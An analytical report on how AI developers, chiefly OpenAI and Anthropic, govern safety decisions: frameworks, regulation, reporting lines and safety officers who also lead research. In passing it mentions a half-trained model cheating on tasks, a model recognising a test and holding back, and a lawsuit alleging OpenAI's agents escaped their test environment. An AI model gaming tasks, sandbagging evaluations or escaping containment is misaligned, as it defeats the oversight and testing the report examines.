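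The 2025 framework sends every covered deployment to the SAG, but by November OpenAI was describing referral to the group as optional. If OpenAI chose the new wording deliberately, SAG review is no longer guaranteed. The wording may just be loose drafting in a public post, in which case the 2025 framework still applies.

The two companies also differ on who can change the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the SAG recommends changes and the leadership decides, as it does on releases, although the board can reverse a decision. Material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework go to the SSC and the board of the Irish company "for oversight", which does not require their approval. Anthropic's arrangement is better on this point, because the two people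 bound by the rules cannot relax them without the board's approval.

### How twelve companies scored

The other developers wrote less about the people who make safety decisions, and their 2025 frameworks mostly described them by rank or function. When the public does not know who these people are, it is hard to tell whether they have conflicts of interest. Microsoft went somewhat further than the others by placing its framework under internal audit and board oversight.

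The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each score comes with the passages that support it, the reasoning behind it and a suggestion for improvement.

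Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in risk governance, which included decision-making, internal challenge, audit and board oversight. The median there was 20%, against 75% for the combined best practices. The researchers suggest that developers could copy many risk governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for measuring the risks of advanced AI are still under development.

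The median score among the twelve companies for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% because its framework described a similar position in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. The study credited none of the other eight, including OpenAI, with such a role. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal audit. The researchers also found that it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

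These scores measure what companies had written down. The researchers acknowledge that practice may differ, that scoring involves judgement, and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They also used a benchmark that some of them had helped create, so a company that managed risk well in an unfamiliar way might score badly. The main limitation for assessing independence is that a company can score well for describing a risk officer who has a large stake in the outcome. Anthropic's 75% is good evidence that the post exists and has defined duties, but weak evidence that its holder is free of conflicts.

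Anthropic has since replaced the framework that the study scored, so the study's figures for Anthropic do not describe the current text. The Responsible Scaling Officer still has a similar role. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to call for external reviews and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's version history. Anthropic might therefore score higher for outside oversight in a new assessment, though probably not for the officer's independence.

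The OpenAI Preparedness Framework that the researchers scored was still the published version in September 2026. OpenAI's newer document mentions a head of preparedness, a head of safety systems and a chief compliance officer, but only as people who may propose amendments. That might earn OpenAI the partial credit that Microsoft received for a related role. California's law has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, so a low score from 2025 may no longer reflect a company's current documents.

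### What the law adds

The main legal and political texts on the subject are the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an accord that companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Their provisions on the people who make safety decisions differ widely.

| Text | Force | Independence of internal decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act | Requires some separation from research and product |
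| SB 53 | Binding | Requires only disclosure |
| RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Requires mainly disclosure |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Silent, on its reported terms |

The EU code goes furthest. Its safety and security chapter, from July 2025, divides responsibility for severe risks among several roles. Executives who run research or product development are responsible for managing the risks, because they control the activities that create them. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how the company manages the risks and is responsible for assessing them. This executive must not also run research or product development. A board committee or another independent body oversees the whole process, and an internal auditor or equivalent checks that it works.

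A company that follows this arrangement, as far as it suits the risks of its models, counts as meeting the code's requirement to define responsibilities clearly. Other arrangements may also meet it, so the separation is strongly expected but not mandatory. The separation also applies to the executive who assesses risk, who need not have the power to stop a release. A company could therefore divide responsibilities as the code suggests and still let a head of product accept a risk over the chief risk officer's objection.

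The code also requires companies to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. It is less specific about incentives, which it mentions in a list of signs of a healthy risk culture. One sign is that staff have incentives and a degree of independence that discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment. This addresses pay more directly than anything in Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework, but it does not prohibit a safety officer from owning shares. If a company claimed that its ordinary share grants were compatible with unbiased work, a regulator could not cite a numerical limit in the code to dispute the claim.

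Outsiders may also be unable to see how a company has complied with the code. OpenAI names the board of its Irish company as the overseer for EU purposes, but it does not name an executive who monitors risk and is barred from running research. OpenAI's public document is a summary of the framework it maintains under the code, so the EU's AI Office, which supervises developers, may know more than the public. Meta declined to sign the code.

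California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's internal governance practices for ensuring that it carries out its safety processes, but the law sets no standard for those practices. A developer could comply by writing that its chief executive decides alone, on the advice of the head of product, and then following that procedure.

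According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. That is small compared with the revenue at stake in a major release. The fines also give companies a reason to promise little, since a precise commitment is easier to break than a vague one. Critics of OpenAI's second framework think this is why it is less detailed than the first, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says instead that the Preparedness Framework reflects its own evolving practices and uses different definitions from those in the law. Whichever explanation is right, a rule requiring members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to declare their interests would have more legal force in the second framework than in the Preparedness Framework.

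New York came close to a firmer requirement. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required each developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. This would have helped the public know whose interests to examine, but it would not have restricted those interests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like SB 53, relies mainly on companies to describe their own arrangements.

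The White House accord has no legal force. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, but not with Microsoft or Amazon. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves. The accord's reported terms cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An outside auditor could find faults that employees had missed or chosen to overlook. But the reported terms don't limit the shares or other positions held by employees who make safety decisions about models, and a board committee adds independence only if its members are independent.

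## Reporting lines of safety officers and advisory groups

Everyone who makes or advises on safety decisions at a developer has a boss who can influence those decisions without discussing them. For the chief executive, that boss is the board.

### How a boss affects a ruling

Suppose a safety officer thinks a new model is close to a threshold and wants six more weeks to test it. Her manager writes the appraisal that helps determine her pay and promotion. She may ask for only three weeks because she expects him to refuse six, and an auditor who later looked for a disagreement would find none.

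A safety officer's superior also decides how many people test a model, which tests they run first and when they get access. If they get access only a week before launch, the officer can give her honest opinion and still miss a danger. Her superior can also move her to another project, perhaps for a good reason, and her successor may need months to learn the job.

He also affects what the board hears. Directors cannot read every test result, so somebody has to summarise them. A tester might write that the model gave a novice no clear help, but that there was no time for the longer test. Two summaries later, the board may read only that the model gave no clear help. If each of three managers passes on nine in ten of the doubts that reach them, only about 73% get past all three. Each manager has been fairly conscientious, but the loss is serious if the missing doubts would have delayed a release.

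A different boss would not remove every bias, because the officer would keep her friendships with the researchers and her loyalty to the company.

### Four possible superiors

A safety officer could report to the head of research, the chief executive, a board committee, or both an executive and a board committee.

The head of research understands the tests and can change a training run the same day, but he also has to explain any delay to the chief executive. When the safety officer wants more time and the research team wants to move on, the head of research decides, and his superiors may never learn of the disagreement.

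Reporting to the chief executive gives a safety officer more standing, because other executives cannot easily ignore her. The chief executive can also weigh the interests of the whole company, including the harm an accident would do to it. However, the chief executive has at least as much reason as the head of research to want a model released, and less time to study the evidence.

Anthropic requires both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) to approve a Risk Report, but its policy does not specify whom the RSO reports to. If the RSO reports to the chief executive, the RSO could still refuse to approve a report, but doing so would take more courage than if the chief executive were not the RSO's boss.

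A board committee is less involved in launch dates than an executive is, and a safety officer who reports to it can describe her doubts in her own words. But the directors depend on her to explain the science and may meet only every few weeks or months. Researchers might also become guarded around someone who reports directly to the board. A committee whose members care mainly about growth would be no better a supervisor than an executive with the same priorities.

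A safety officer could also have two superiors, as heads of internal audit often do. An executive would make sure she had an office, a team and access to the models, while a board committee would set her pay and receive her findings unedited. The arrangement fails if the executive writes her appraisal and the committee just signs it. Otherwise it suits a safety officer better than the other three arrangements, because she needs to work closely with researchers and still be able to reach conclusions they dislike.

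### What happened at banks

Banks provide some evidence on whether it matters whom a safety officer reports to. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, many banks had a chief risk officer, an executive who monitors how much the bank could lose, and the crisis tested these officers' judgement.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared American banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board with banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Banks whose officer reported to the board had better share returns and a better return on equity during the crisis, which mostly means that they lost less. The difference was statistically significant, though not necessarily large.

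The usual signs of good governance, such as an independent board, did not help in the same way. Most had no clear relationship with the banks' performance in the crisis, and some were associated with worse results. Independent directors who wanted higher returns may have encouraged the lending that later went bad. A board committee may therefore not be a cautious superior.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) used an index to measure how strong and independent the risk function was at about seventy of the largest American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1995 to 2010. The index covered whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with that of others, including the chief executive, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

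Companies that scored higher on the index before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and performed better. They also had lower tail risk, measured by how far a company's shares fell on its worst trading days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next. But the index measures rank, pay and committee work more than reporting lines, so the results are more direct evidence for giving a risk officer seniority than for having the officer report to any particular person.

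Neither study can rule out that boards worried about losses both asked the risk officer to report to them and turned down risky loans. If so, changing the reporting line at a reckless bank would achieve little. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each year's index with the next year's results, which makes it less likely that the results caused the index, but a cautious culture that lasts for decades could still affect both.

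The results might not carry over to AI developers even if the reporting line did protect the banks. When a loan goes bad, the bank's shareholders lose money, so directors who serve those shareholders have a reason to listen to a risk officer. If an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the harm falls on people outside the company, so a board could listen carefully to its safety officer and still accept that risk.

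A bank's directors can compare a risk officer's warnings with long records of defaults, and government supervisors also examine the bank. An AI safety officer often has to interpret a handful of disputed tests of a model unlike any before it. If she is too strict or too lenient, her board may not find out for years. Because of these differences, the bank studies are modest evidence for having safety officers report directly to the board, though such a reporting line is easy to set up.

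### OpenAI's preparedness post from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's leaders can rearrange its safety posts freely and have often done so. Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became its first head of preparedness in late 2023 and led the team that tested models for catastrophic risks. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) when OpenAI set it up in May 2024, which gave him a direct route to the board.

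In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry to research on AI reasoning without announcing it, according to Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter on AI and capitalism. An anonymous former senior employee told the newsletter that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". OpenAI may have moved him because he was good at reasoning research, and one anonymous source is weak evidence of a worse motive. Whatever the reason, the company could remove its main assessor of catastrophic risk from that role without the public knowing.

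Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the team, and Tejal Patwardhan managed its daily work. Quiñonero Candela left the post around March 2025 and became what he described as an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare. He later moved to lead recruiting, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

OpenAI did not replace him immediately. A spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that the company had divided preparedness work among several teams and put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, had been leading the group for two months. The spokesperson said she made all the decisions about which safeguards were necessary. If so, her manager could have influenced many of those decisions at once.

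OpenAI's head of preparedness post stayed empty for most of a year. In December 2025 the company advertised it at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. The post was in the Safety Systems department, which Johannes Heidecke then led. SiliconANGLE reported that the new head would develop threat models, run tests, set thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards or limits on its release. The listing also called for work with the research, policy and product teams.

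In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. Chief executive Sam Altman announced the appointment and planned to work with Scandinaro on changes across the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro's post was below Heidecke's on the organisation chart, but he also seems to have had Altman's attention. Such access can be useful, but the chief executive can withdraw it at any time.

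By the end of July, Scandinaro had moved to another subject, and none of the three heads of preparedness had kept the job for a full year. A new head needs time to learn which colleagues' test reports to trust, and each of the three left soon after they could have learned this.

### The July 2026 merger

OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one leader in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) cites Wired's report of a memo in which chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese had been a vice president of research and head of alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. She became vice president of research and safety, a new post.

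Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving. Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese, while OpenAI looked for a permanent one. Stan counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead.

Agarwal also left OpenAI that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). OpenAI lost its head of safety systems and the SAG's 2025 leader within weeks of each other, at about the time its head of preparedness changed jobs. The article also reports that several commercial executives left, and one unnamed source described the departures as overdue removals of underperforming leaders. Because the turnover went well beyond safety, it does not by itself suggest that OpenAI wanted to weaken its safety staff.

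### The dispute over the preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the team's work, with different people responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity. According to the report, the company said it was streamlining before listing its shares.

OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team. A spokesperson said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety". Constantin (2026) added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, an article based on the Financial Times report. She admitted that she should have asked OpenAI for comment first, and noted that the newspaper had not withdrawn its story.

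OpenAI's statement and the newspaper's account, as Constantin relays it, both describe senior staff dividing the work by type of risk, but they differ on whether those people still form a team. Neither describes anyone below Jain as responsible for all the catastrophic risks.

Scandinaro, who had held that responsibility, stayed at OpenAI but moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, according to Adnkronos' Italian news report *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. "Disbanded" may therefore be too strong, but OpenAI appears to have removed the layer of management that considered only these risks. The arrangement also resembles the one the company described in April 2025, when the preparedness post was vacant.

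The change could matter when risks combine. Suppose a model is slightly below the thresholds for both cybersecurity and self-improvement. Each lead could correctly report that the model has not crossed their threshold, even though the combination of skills would worry someone who saw both results. Jain can consider the results together, but she also runs the rest of the safety department. The SAG can too, if somebody refers the model to it.

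### Who reports to whom now

The table gives OpenAI's safety posts as of August 2026.

| Post | Holder | Superior |
|---|---|---|
| Vice president of research and safety | Mia Glaese | Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Head of safety | Saachi Jain | Mia Glaese |
| Leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement | Not named in OpenAI's statement | Saachi Jain |
| Head of preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro until about July; no successor named in OpenAI's statement | The head of safety systems, judging by the 2025 job listing |
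| Chair of the SAG | Sandhini Agarwal in 2025; left OpenAI in July 2026 | The group advises OpenAI's leadership |

The entry for Glaese's superior comes from *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, an aidatumpoint blog post critical of the merger. It is a weak source, but the claim fits with the fact that Chen announced the new structure. Jain's status is also a little uncertain. She was interim head in July, but OpenAI's August statement left out the word "interim". Anyone in an interim post has an extra reason to please the people who will fill it permanently.

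A lead who thinks a model is too dangerous to release would normally tell Jain, who would tell Glaese, who would tell Chen. All three may take the warning seriously, but it leaves the research organisation only if someone decides to raise it elsewhere.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is the main route for taking a safety concern past the research executives, because under the 2025 Preparedness Framework it advises the company's leadership. The merger did not formally change this route, so the SAG could still tell Sam Altman that a model had crossed a threshold when the research executives disagreed.

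In practice, the merger probably weakened the SAG's independence from research. Much of its evidence now comes from testers whose managers answer to Chen. Some members may also work under Glaese or Chen, but the framework does not name the members, so outsiders cannot tell whether only a few or most of them do.

A member who is a lawyer or a head of security does not have to report to anyone in research, and the group can still consult outside experts if it distrusts the tests. These protections help only in cases referred to the group, and referral may now be optional.

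### Whether safety belongs inside research

Chen defended the merger as a way to give safety staff more influence. He told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). This is a serious argument because researchers choose the data and rewards that shape a model's behaviour months before release. A safety specialist involved at that stage can suggest a different reward. After the model is finished, they may be able to do little more than filter its answers or ask for a delay.

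Colleagues in the same organisation also hear about problems sooner. A researcher who notices that a half-trained model has started to cheat on its tasks may mention it to someone at the next desk but might not write a formal report to another department. A boss with authority over both groups can also enforce a safety rule quickly, as when Glaese insisted in the summer of 2026 that training runs meet the tightened rules.

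OpenAI dissolved three separate teams, Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, between 2024 and early 2026, according to Adnkronos. A small team outside the main line of work is easy to close, and its advice may be easy to ignore.

aidatumpoint objects that safety staff now answer to executives whose main job is research. Chen's memo lends the objection some support. He explained that the demands on safety were growing because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them in shorter cycles, which made coordination harder. OpenAI could respond to the lack of time by coordinating more closely or by releasing models more slowly, and a chief research officer has good reasons to think of coordination first.

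Working inside the company does not guarantee influence over its work. David Robinson, who led safety transparency at OpenAI, left in the autumn of 2026 after more than three years there. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports his argument that he should have stayed and fought to change how the company thinks about safety, but that its pace made this next to impossible. He is only one former employee, and his job was different from testing models. He and Chen both describe a company moving very fast, but they draw opposite conclusions about what an insider can do there.

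We can learn little about the merger from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Wired reported the merger on 10 July, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped their test environment. No court has ruled on this allegation. If it is true, the failures probably began under the old reporting lines, which evidently did not prevent them.

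Much of the disagreement comes from treating safety as a single job. Under Heidecke, Safety Systems both worked on making models behave well and tested them for dangerous capabilities. People who build safeguards benefit greatly from sitting with the researchers and lose little by sharing a boss with them, but people who judge whether those safeguards are good enough need a boss who can accept an unwelcome answer. OpenAI could leave the builders under Glaese and have the SSC set the testing lead's pay and hear the test results directly. The testers would lose some of the informal contact that Chen values, so they would need a firm right to see models during training.

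## Safety decision-makers who also lead research or product

It is common for the people who make safety decisions about frontier models to also hold a post in research, product or general management. A safety officer who disagrees with the head of research can take the dispute to somebody else, but if one person holds both jobs, there may be no dispute for others to review.

### Judging one's own targets

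Self-review occurs when a safety officer has to judge work he directed. Suppose a company's chief scientist is also its safety officer. In January, he decides that the next model should be able to carry out a week of research without help. He chooses the training methods, secures the computing power and promises the chief executive results by June. In June, he must decide whether the model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards and whether the planned ones are adequate.

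His research post gives him conflicting incentives when he rules on whether a model crosses the threshold. A model that does is a success for him as a scientist, so pride could lead him to overrate it. But crossing the threshold may also bring extra security work and a delay, which gives him a reason to underrate it. When he rules on the safeguards, his interests all favour leniency, because he wants to use the model and heavy monitoring would slow down his researchers.

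By June he has also spent five months telling colleagues that his approach works. In the company valuation experiments, advisers on a flat fee came to favour their client's side within one session.

A head of product faces other pressures, such as meeting a launch date she has promised customers. When a filter blocks harmless questions, hundreds of biologists complain to her, but she gets no similar feedback when it prevents an attack. A chief executive faces the pressures of both research and product and is also responsible for revenue.

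When different people hold the two jobs, the research lead has to explain why the model is safe enough and the safety officer has to explain any doubts, and someone can record the argument. A person who holds both jobs may weigh the same points honestly but leave no record of it.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officers

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), as GovAI notes. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held the post first while also serving as chief technology officer. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, took over in October 2024 while serving as chief science officer, according to the announcement *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*.

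The October 2024 revision expanded the RSO's duties, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It also replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that fixed tests could miss new dangers. Those are good reasons, but the change left more to the judgment of the people who assess the argument, including Kaplan, who had just become RSO.

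Kaplan helped develop constitutional AI, a method of training models to follow written principles, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*. When he judges whether a model will behave well, he is therefore partly judging his own work. He also owns about 242 million Anthropic shares.

It is harder to establish whether Kaplan is still the RSO. Mint described him as chief science officer in October 2026, but Anthropic's current policy does not name the RSO, though one line would settle the question. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an April 2026 post by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, listed the "CSO" among the people who could veto big advances in capability. The policy gives that power to the RSO, so Mowshowitz apparently took the chief science officer to be the same person. Kaplan probably still held the post then, but an abbreviation in a newsletter is weak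 evidence.

His title also leaves some doubt about how closely he directs the training of any particular model. If he mostly advises the teams that train the models, he is reviewing less of his own work than the chief scientist in the example.

The conflict is sharpest for automated research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus Anthropic published before listing its shares that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic doesn't need its models to be good at making weapons, so the danger covered by that threshold is a side effect of other goals. But if Mowshowitz has read the plan correctly, success at automating research is both the company's main technical goal and the event that the automated-research threshold is meant to detect. A chief science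 officer who is also the RSO would be working towards that event and deciding whether it had happened.

### The officer's six duties

Version 3.4 lists six duties for the RSO. The assessments in the second column follow from what each duty involves and apply to any RSO who also leads research.

| Duty | Conflict with leading research |
|---|---|
| Propose updates to the policy | Strong, because the policy limits the officer's own research |
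| Approve development and deployment decisions | Strong, because the models come from that research |
| Review major contracts for consistency with the policy | Usually weak, though a partner might supply money or computing power that the research needs |
| Oversee the policy's implementation, including whether it has enough resources | Strong when safety work and research need the same people or computers |
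| Receive and address reports of possible breaches | Strong when a report concerns the research teams or the officer |
| Make judgement calls on interpretation | Strong when the reading decides whether a model can go ahead |

A head of sales would have nearly the opposite problem. She could judge a training run with some detachment, but she would be reviewing contracts her own department had negotiated. A company lawyer might have fewer conflicts than either of them but would depend on others to explain the test results.

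The approval duty matters most, but investors would have struggled to learn about it from the prospectus alone. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found the prospectus unclear about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, found the answer in the separate scaling policy. According to Sharma, the prospectus describes case-by-case decisions and a Frontier Red Team that checks each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers.

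The duty to oversee implementation is less prominent, but it could put an RSO who also leads research in an odd position. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, human or AI. The RSO oversees this plan, and the people monitored most closely would include the researchers he leads. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry adopt controls at the automated-research threshold that would bind even a company's chief executive and "its most privileged technical employees". An RSO who is also chief science officer would presumably be one of those employees, so he would be supervising restrictions on himself.

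Anthropic also concedes that its safety goals sometimes need "sacrifices" from several parts of the company. If a safety project needs engineers who are busy with the next model, a research leader who grants the request gives up something he wants. An officer who doesn't lead research could ask for the engineers more easily, but might have more trouble getting them.

### Changing the policy he applies

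In December 2023, ten months before he became RSO, Kaplan told a US Senate forum that the policy implicitly required Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up (*Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan, 2023). He presented the pause as a useful incentive, because researchers who wanted a larger model would have to solve the safety problems first. He hoped that if other companies adopted the same standard, competition would push them all to solve such problems.

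Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Kaplan gave Time magazine the same reason that appears in the policy, saying the company did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

If Kaplan was still Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in February and the company followed its current procedure for policy changes, he and the chief executive proposed removing a rule that could have stopped his own research. That would be a conflict of interest even if his argument for removing it was right.

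Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original promise, also advocated the change, according to a companion post by Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz still thought that Anthropic had broken promises that others had relied on, though he gave it credit for admitting the change in advance. An RSO with no research post would have faced the same competitors and might have reached Kaplan's conclusion, but the board would then have heard it from someone whose own work was not threatened by the old rule.

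Smaller revisions may matter as much, because they can decide a close case. In April 2026 Anthropic changed how it determines whether a model has crossed the automated-research threshold, and called some of the changes substantive. In July it revised the threshold again to deal with a difficult case, in which AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other causes slow it down so much that the overall pace stays the same or falls. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold.

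If progress would have fallen to half its former pace without AI tools, and the tools double it, the overall pace looks normal even though AI is responsible for half of it. Anthropic has a coherent reason for leaving this case out of its threshold. It designed the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and there is less reason to expect that when the pace is steady.

But Anthropic made this choice only weeks before it ruled in August that it had not reached the threshold. Under the policy, the same two people can propose the definition and approve the risk assessment that applies it. They may have been correcting a flaw, and the board had to approve the new wording. Still, directors who are not AI researchers would find it hard to tell whether a change corrects a flaw or merely suits the company. They could ask a specialist who does not work on the models for a written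 opinion on each change to a threshold.

Some changes have strengthened oversight, such as the new powers over outside reviews that the trust gained in April. If Anthropic followed its procedure, the RSO helped propose this stronger check on his own decisions. This counts against the idea that someone in a dual role will use every revision to loosen constraints on research.

### Complaints about the officer

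Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is among those who receive staff reports of possible breaches. The company's May 2025 policy already let employees notify the officer anonymously. Anonymity protects employees less when the officer leads research. If only a dozen people know about a training run, a detailed report about it probably came from one of them, and the officer may know all twelve.

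The policy helps by also letting complaints go to an executive who does not report to the RSO and, if they are about the RSO, to a director. A researcher who believes that the RSO approved a model after ignoring a required assessment can therefore complain without going through him or anyone who works for him, and someone on the board will learn of it.

The weakness is that a director can also be an executive. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a board member and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, as the board's chair. On a plain reading, Dario Amodei could be both the executive who does not report to the RSO and the director. He may also have approved the decision the researcher is complaining about. He and Kaplan are old colleagues and are two of the seven co-founders who together control 50.1% of the votes on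 general shareholder matters.

Anthropic could close this gap by sending such reports to a director who does not work for the company. Its board has a safety and risk committee whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic may already send them these reports, but the policy does not require it.

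The policy also does not specify who investigates a complaint about the RSO. Anthropic promises to look into reports promptly, correct any problems it finds and protect people who complain from retaliation. But addressing reports is one of the RSO's duties, and the policy does not explicitly require him to step aside when a report is about him. If the company confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public. A director could question a dismissed complaint after the next quarterly update.

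A complaints system would miss most of the harm a dual role can do, even if it worked perfectly. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy, but an officer who follows every step while giving his own model the benefit of the doubt has probably not breached it. A researcher who thinks he was too lenient would have to say so in the internal feedback on the Risk Report, which goes to the board and the trust, but normally after the decision.

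### Decision-makers at the other developers

In April 2025, Google DeepMind said that Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, led its AGI Safety Council, one of the internal councils in its 2025 framework. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Legg's position resembles Kaplan's, except that other council members have a chance to object. Whether they would object depends partly on how many of them also work in research.

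The ranks and functions listed in the 2025 frameworks of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI still give some information about dual roles. Microsoft's executive officers and Amazon's senior leaders run businesses, so they have dual roles by design. They may know less about a model than a chief scientist does and take less pride in it, but they have more reason to worry about sales. Microsoft also lets delegates decide, and a delegate could be a full-time safety specialist or the head of the product in question, who would also have a dual role.

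Meta's "senior decision-makers" could come from almost any part of the company. xAI's "risk owners" are the hardest to assess. They could be specialists who each work on one danger, which would make xAI's arrangement the most independent of the four, but they could equally be product managers who take on a risk in addition to their product work.

Stokel-Walker notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. Mia Glaese has held a single post covering both research and safety since July 2026.

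| Developer | Safety role | Holder | Other post | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | RSO | Sam McCandlish | Co-founder and chief technology officer | Until October 2024 |
| Anthropic | RSO | Jared Kaplan | Co-founder and chief science officer | From October 2024, probably until at least April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Approves Risk Reports with the RSO | Dario Amodei | Chief executive, co-founder and director | July 2026 policy |
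| OpenAI | Makes or delegates the final decision on release | Sam Altman | Chief executive | 2025 framework |
| OpenAI | Vice president of research and safety | Mia Glaese | The post itself includes research | Since July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Leads the AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg | Co-founder and chief AGI scientist | April 2025 |
| Meta | Decides on risk | "Senior decision-makers" | Senior management | 2025 framework |
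| Microsoft | Decides on risk | Executive officers or their delegates | General management, except perhaps for delegates | 2025 framework |
| Amazon | Decides on risk | Senior leadership | General management | 2025 framework |
| xAI | Responsible for particular risks | "Risk owners" | Unclear from the term | 2025 framework |

If Kaplan and Legg run research, neither could be the separate risk executive that the EU's code of practice expects. Their companies may have given that job to someone else.

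### The case for dual roles

Kaplan made much of the case for combining safety with research in his Senate statement. He argued that the worst dangers might appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need to work with those models and even develop them. He said they also need an organisation that can quickly put their findings into real systems. This is a strong argument for having safety researchers study models inside an AI developer, but a company could accept all of it and still have someone outside research decide whether a model goes ahead.

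A more direct defence is that the officer has to understand the evidence. A model may score low on a test for dangerous capabilities because the testers gave it poor instructions, or because it recognised the test and held back. A chief scientist has a good chance of noticing this, whereas an officer without technical training might accept the low score as reassuring.

The August 2026 ruling on automated research is a partial test of that defence. Anthropic knew its own models best, yet METR, working from the company's figures, thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. The disagreement does not prove the ruling wrong or biased, but it suggests that technical authority inside the company is less decisive on close questions than its defenders might hope, and that outsiders with good data can contribute.

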